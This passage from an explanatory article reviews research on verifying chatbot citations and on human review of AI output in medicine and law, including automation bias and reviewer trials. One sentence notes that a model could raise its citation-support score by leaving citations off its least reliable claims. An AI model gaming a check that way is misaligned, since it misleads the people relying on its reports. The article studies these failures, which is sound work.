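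It may be easier to stop a chatbot from writing bad references than to catch them later. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a method in which a program fetches the official record and the model corrects its reference to match. The method worked best as a separate step, introducing errors into 0.8% of details, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and fetched the record in the same step.

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant that answers from a research group's own collection of papers. A separate program checks the citations and adds a warning to any answer containing one it can't verify. When the researchers tested the assistant with 300 fabricated references, it invented no citations to the collection. When they removed the paper that held the answer, it declined to answer about eight or nine in ten of the questions it had previously got right. Declining is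 good behaviour, but it makes the assistant useful only for questions the group's papers cover.

### The support check

Once a source is known to exist, a support check requires someone to obtain it, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. For a medical study, the reader checks who took part, what the researchers measured, how large the effect was and how sure they were of it. For a court case, the reader checks that the court decided the point and that the passage doesn't come from a dissent. A paper's abstract or a database's summary of a case often isn't enough.

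This takes judgment, whereas in a computer-checked mathematical proof, software can verify every step from the axioms to the conclusion.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of unsupported citations in medicine. It introduced SourceCheckup, a program that compared chatbots' medical statements with the sources they cited. Depending on the model, between about 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. These figures sound worse than they are, because one unsupported statement makes a whole answer fail. If an answer has five statements and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, all five will be supported only 59% of the time. The models tested are also old by now.

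A newer study shows that a chatbot can be right even when its source doesn't support what it says. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, gave three OpenAI models the reports of 97 medical trials and asked them to judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its results, and to explain why. When the researchers reduced the judgments to two categories, 90% to 98% matched those of human reviewers. But the trial reports supported only 60% to 65% of what the models wrote.

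The true share may be higher. GPT-5, which checked the answers, was given only the five passages from each report that a search program ranked as most relevant, so it could have missed support elsewhere. Some correct answers also depend on what a report leaves out, which no passage can confirm. GPT-5 also checked its own answers, which received the highest score of the three, 64.3%.

Chatbots that write long research reports have a similar problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. Software then tested whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

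| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a link, sees a page about the right subject and moves on would miss most of these failures.

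More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's tool calls, such as web searches, from two to 150, the share of claims that the sources supported fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They suspect that models mix up facts when combining many sources. Their method may exaggerate the problem because it counts uncertain cases as unsupported. It also treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, though some of those sentences may have been the model's own commentary.

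Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a test in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In another test, based on tasks from users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Results also depend on which citations a checker opens. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 30% to 46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Many of the others were supported by a different source the answer cited, or by a search result it didn't cite. A checker who opens only the nearest link would wrongly count these claims as unsupported. But an ordinary reader would probably also open only that link, and would be unable to confirm the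 claim.

Recent evidence is scarcer for law. In tests by Fan and colleagues, about a third of leading models' legal claims failed even with search, but this figure includes both bad references and real sources that didn't support the claim.

### Whether a model can do the support check

Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, so their results depend on its accuracy. In work on SourceCheckup, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The judge that Fan and colleagues used also matched people 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. Doctors also disagree with each other, so some of the remaining 12% is not model error.

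Suppose a model misjudges 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones, and 20 of the 100 claims in a document are unsupported. It will catch about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about ten of the 80 supported claims, so nearly two-thirds of its flags will be right. With a similar error rate, a tool that looks for fabricated references would have a far smaller share of correct flags, because fabricated references are much rarer than unsupported claims. A model that checks support is well worth using for someone who would otherwise check nothing.

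The two errors that it misses may be the worst, because Liu and colleagues found that models have the most trouble with claims that stretch a source's meaning. Readers also find such errors hard to notice. A model should at least quote the passage it relies on, as GPT-5 had to do in the study of medical trials, so that a person can read that passage without rereading the whole source.

### One legal citation and one medical claim

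Suppose a chatbot writes that lawyers may not use AI for legal research, and cites *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023). The numbers mean the decision starts on page 443 of volume 678 of a series of federal court decisions. A reader can use a free case-law website to confirm in about a minute that the case is there, with the right name, court and year.

If a report cites Judge Castel's decision in Mata v. Avianca for the claim that he penalised lawyers for using AI, a checker will find that the decision exists but doesn't support the claim. Castel penalised the lawyers for citing invented cases and standing by them. He wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, a sentence that a reader can find quickly by searching the decision for "artificial intelligence".

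Confirming a claim usually takes longer than refuting one, because the reader has to make sure that no other passage limits it. If a lawyer spends half an hour on each case and charges $300 an hour, checking a brief with 30 citations will take 15 hours and cost $4,500. The median penalty Vaquill found in cases involving US lawyers was $3,000. Lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite anyway, but one who skips this work may save more than the typical penalty.

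Now suppose the chatbot writes that taking blood pressure pills at bedtime instead of in the morning nearly halves the risk of serious heart and circulation problems. It cites the Hygia trial, which Hermida and colleagues published in the *European Heart Journal*. PubMed lists the paper, so it passes the existence check in about a minute. The trial followed around 19,000 people in Spain and reported a 45% lower risk of a combined outcome that included heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, so the claim also passes the support check.

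The advice is still doubtful. In 2022, the TIME trial of about 21,000 people in the UK found that the time of day made no real difference to heart attacks, strokes or deaths from these causes. Someone who reads only the cited paper, however carefully, will not learn this. They would have to search for other trials of the same question and decide which to believe, and that could take an expert hours.

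There are few measurements of how long people spend on checks like these. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking chatbots' answers to background questions from medical reviews took 10 to 30 minutes per review in one set and 15 to 60 minutes in another. Software is much cheaper, and Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of running RefChecker at about four cents per paper in one large scan. That covers only checking whether the references exist, not the time people spend looking into the flags. If the tool flagged 15 of a paper's 30 references and each flag took five minutes, someone would spend 75 minutes on them.

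### What passes both checks

The blood pressure claim shows why readers need to ask more than the usual two questions, whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a third, whether the source is good enough for what they plan to do. That depends on the study's design, how recent it is and whom it covers.

A correctly cited source may no longer be valid. For example, a brief could accurately cite *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) for the rule that courts should defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the US Supreme Court overruled that decision in 2024. A chatbot trained on decades of decisions applying *Chevron* could easily present it as current law. Lawyers can catch this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case and warns if a court has overruled it.

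Medical papers can lose their standing much faster. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among COVID-19 patients. About two weeks later, three of its four authors retracted it because they couldn't verify the data. Anyone who checks a claim against a PDF saved before the retraction will find that the paper exists and supports the claim. The journal's website and PubMed both show the retraction, so the current record is worth checking even for a reader who already has the full text.

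A weak study is harder to spot because no database labels it as weak. If researchers gave Somnarel, the fictional sleeping pill, to 12 healthy students for a week and none fell, a chatbot could accurately report that a trial found no falls among people taking the drug. The citation would pass both checks, but a doctor could learn almost nothing from the trial about the risk to an 80-year-old in a nursing home.

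Both checks also skip any claim that has no citation, such as the wrong dose in the doctor's note about Somnarel. A report of "no problems found" could then make the doctor trust the dose more. The software that Onweller and colleagues used scored only claims it could connect to a citation, so a model could improve its score by leaving citations off its least reliable claims.

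## What human review can and cannot catch

A reviewer can notice a wrong claim even if it has no citation. A pharmacist who knows that elderly patients usually take 5 mg of Somnarel, the fictional sleeping pill, would question a note that recommends 20 mg. A receptionist probably wouldn't, unless they had a drug reference book and a reason to consult it. Either of them would also need enough time to read the note properly and the authority to send it back.

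Review often fails because the reviewer lacks time or a reason to doubt the text. Peter LoDuca had the authority to stop the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, but he trusted his colleague and read it only for style. In a hypothetical case, a junior doctor is too busy to do more than skim a faulty discharge summary before signing it. The police leaders who approved the report on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans had little reason to doubt a document that agreed with what they already thought.

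### Automation bias

Reviewers who have the knowledge, time and authority to reject a machine's answer may still accept it because of automation bias. The bias can also lead them to overlook a problem that the machine didn't mention. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of AI in medical diagnosis and found small experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

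Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

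Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion, although they could see the scans themselves.

The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how they would have performed without one. Correct suggestions may have helped them, which would explain part of the gap. The suggestions were also simulated ratings shown beside images, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how people review text.

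In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from AI on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Along with their usual resources, they could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case, and about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

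The researchers gave half of the doctors ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed advice must have lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

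These doctors were evidently still susceptible to bad advice after a 20-hour course. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group without AI, so the doctors who received flawed advice could, in principle, have done better than they would have alone. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this second comparison. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI.

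Fluent text may make automation bias stronger, because a chatbot often gives wrong answers without the hesitation or vagueness that an unsure colleague might show. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". Checking a page of prose also takes longer than checking a rating against a scan, and Liu, Han and colleagues report that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. But none of these experiments compared fluent wrong answers with clumsily worded wrong answers, so the effect of fluency itself is still a plausible guess.

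### Whether explanations help

A fluent explanation could help a reviewer find the flaw in an answer or make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. Some radiologists had no AI advice, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

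| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

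The step-by-step reasoning did not seem to make wrong answers more persuasive. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation, and far less often than with the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets doctors see where the model went wrong, while a list makes them forget diagnoses that aren't on it.

GPT-4 also made fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step, which could explain some of the benefit. On the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning. In another analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes, radiologists still did better with the reasoning, so showing it probably helps, but perhaps by less than 12 points.

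GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists in this experiment, because the radiologists sometimes rejected its correct answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an earlier trial. Doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Human review can therefore introduce errors as well as remove them, particularly when the reviewer is less accurate than the model.

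### Where review worked

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from cardiology. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental Google system, on the records of 107 real patients, most with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Heart specialists then judged both assessments without knowing which was which.

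The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments that cardiologists made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. They found content missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie.

Cardiologists did better with AMIE even though it sometimes hallucinated. In 6.5% of cases, they reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality in the muscle of the left ventricle that wasn't in the patient's imaging report. When the cardiologist asked about it, AMIE corrected the mistake.

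O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identify hallucinations. This is hard to establish from their 6.5% figure, which includes only the hallucinations that cardiologists reported and would omit any they believed. The specialists' verdicts are better evidence, since they should have counted a significant fabrication that the cardiologists missed as an error. About 14 of the 107 AMIE-assisted assessments contained a significant error, compared with 26 of the unassisted ones.

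Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, also found that doctors did better with AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Their final list of up to three diagnoses included the correct diagnosis 74.6% of the time with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it. The unaided doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a real clinic. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

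In this study, when the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, because the cases were hard and people make some of the same mistakes as AI. The 17-point difference might be due to automation bias or chance, but automation bias doesn't explain the whole 55.8%. The same caution applies to the last column of the radiology table.

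*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They trained a program to tell from a doctor's notes whether the chatbot had been involved, and it did little better than guessing. The notes also showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results suggest that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but doctors could still have copied a few dangerous errors without changing the overall pattern.

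### Law students with AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first trial of AI in legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). Students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before answering, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of their work on four of the six tasks.

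The students didn't remove every fabrication. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which covered an early version of the study, reports that the 127 students' submitted work contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI. If each student did two tasks with each tool, that is about one hallucination per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. These figures don't measure how well the students reviewed the text, because nobody knows how many hallucinations they caught before submitting.

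Another trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, tested whether using AI weakens the understanding that a reviewer needs. About 100 law students summarised a legal rule from a set of sources, and half of the students used AI. Everyone then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI. The students who had used it earlier did better, so at least in the short term, using AI left them better prepared to work on their own.

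At the end, all the students used AI to revise their analysis. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually high or low score tends to be followed by one closer to average. But the students also had only 20 minutes to revise, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines, though that is when lawyers may most want to use it.

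### Why the trials disagree

The trials conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Qazi and colleagues measured what happens when half of the advice contains errors, while O'Sullivan and colleagues measured the average effect of advice that was mostly sound. Imagine a doctor who diagnoses 75% of cases correctly alone, 90% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, the doctor's accuracy with AI is:

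90% × (1 − *w*) + 50% × *w*

| Share of advice that is wrong | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 75% |
| 20% | 82% | 75% |
| 37.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 70% | 75% |

This doctor should use the AI unless it is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. But even if only 5% of its advice is wrong, the patients who get the wrong advice are worse off than if the doctor had worked alone. A tool can therefore reduce errors overall and still cause some that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

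The conditions of review differed too. AMIE's cardiologists could open the original scans and question the system about anything odd. After each case, they also had to state whether they had noticed any hallucinations, which probably reminded them to look. Dratsch's radiologists had the scans as well, but the first ten suggestions they saw were all correct, and they had no system to question. No trial varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

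### Ways to improve review

One approach is to mark the passages most likely to be wrong so that reviewers can check them more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this in 2026. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained serious errors planted by the researchers. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a rating with a traffic-light colour. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points.

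The ratings came from other AI models, so the trial also tested AI as a second checker. Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* identifies them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

The method may work less well on a chatbot's own mistakes. A model can detect an error that a researcher planted in its advice more easily than one it would have made itself, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters. If all three models made the same mistake and rated a wrong answer highly, the green light could make a doctor less likely to question that answer.

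Reviewers could also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Sánchez includes this in a description of good practice but notes that nobody has shown that it improves patient outcomes. The closest test is in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where 28 doctors each diagnosed five cases, then saw a model's ten suggestions and finally its reasoning.

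Less experienced doctors improved after seeing the model's output, but specialists did not improve significantly. When the model's list didn't include the right diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve and some did worse, so committing to an answer first did not fully protect them. Because every doctor answered before seeing the model's list, the study can't show whether seeing it first would have made them do worse.

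Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer may also benefit less from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a view, but hardly helped afterwards. A doctor who works through every case alone first won't save any time either. The method makes most sense when a wrong answer would do serious harm.

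Organisations could test their reviewers by planting known errors in the drafts. None of the trials tested this as a safeguard, although several planted errors for research. The main advantage of planting errors is that it shows how much reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, they probably catch about 75% of the real ones too. If they also found 30 real errors, the drafts probably contained about 40, so about ten remain.

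This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 planted errors. The reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors, such as a dose that is ten times too large, are easier to spot than real ones. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the document goes out.

The oldest remedy is a second human reader. Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, compared this with AI-supported reading in about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common than with double reading. So AI can take over some of a second reader's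 work, at least on a narrow task that has been tested on a very large scale. No comparable trial exists for AI-written legal briefs or discharge summaries.

### Two checks in a row

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Take two checks that each miss 20% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, 200 get past the first check. If the misses are independent, the second check catches 160 of those and lets 40 through:

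0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

If the second check misses exactly the errors that the first one missed, all 200 survive and the second check achieves nothing. Most real pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. When each check misses a share *m* of errors and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that survives both is:

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors survive, three times as many as the simple multiplication suggests.

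Reviewers tend to miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everyone to spot and because reviewers often look in the same places. For example, most fabricated references get past peer reviewers, and adding another reviewer who also skips the bibliography would hardly help. A program that only looked up the references would be a much better second check, even if it couldn't assess the paper's argument.

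People may also check less carefully when they know that somebody else will check too. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 20% of errors, but two reviewers who rely on each other miss 45% each. Even if their misses were independent, about 20% of errors would get past both, as many as would get past the one careful reviewer.

### Time and blame

Review takes up some of the time that AI saves. The cardiologists who used AMIE thought it saved them time in 50.5% of cases and caused delays in 18.7%. The Spanish doctors' consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI assistant. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, AI cut the time students spent on most tasks by 12% to 37%. The time spent includes whatever checking they chose to do, which didn't remove all the hallucinations.

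An employer can easily overestimate how much time AI saves. If a doctor takes ten minutes to write a discharge summary and seven minutes to check an AI's draft against the patient's records, AI saves three minutes. If the hospital assumes it saves eight and schedules more patients in that time, the doctor has only two minutes to do a seven-minute check.

The doctor will still sign the summary, and the hospital can still blame them for any mistake they miss. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the company that built it and the organisation that bought it.

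In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their own decisions. But a doctor with two minutes per summary can't do the full check, however accountable they feel. They need a lighter schedule, or permission to refuse drafts they haven't had time to read.

An organisation can look in its records for signs that reviewers are approving drafts without really checking them. If about 5% of an AI's drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer who handles 200 of them should find roughly ten. A reviewer who approved all 200 without a change has almost certainly let some errors through.
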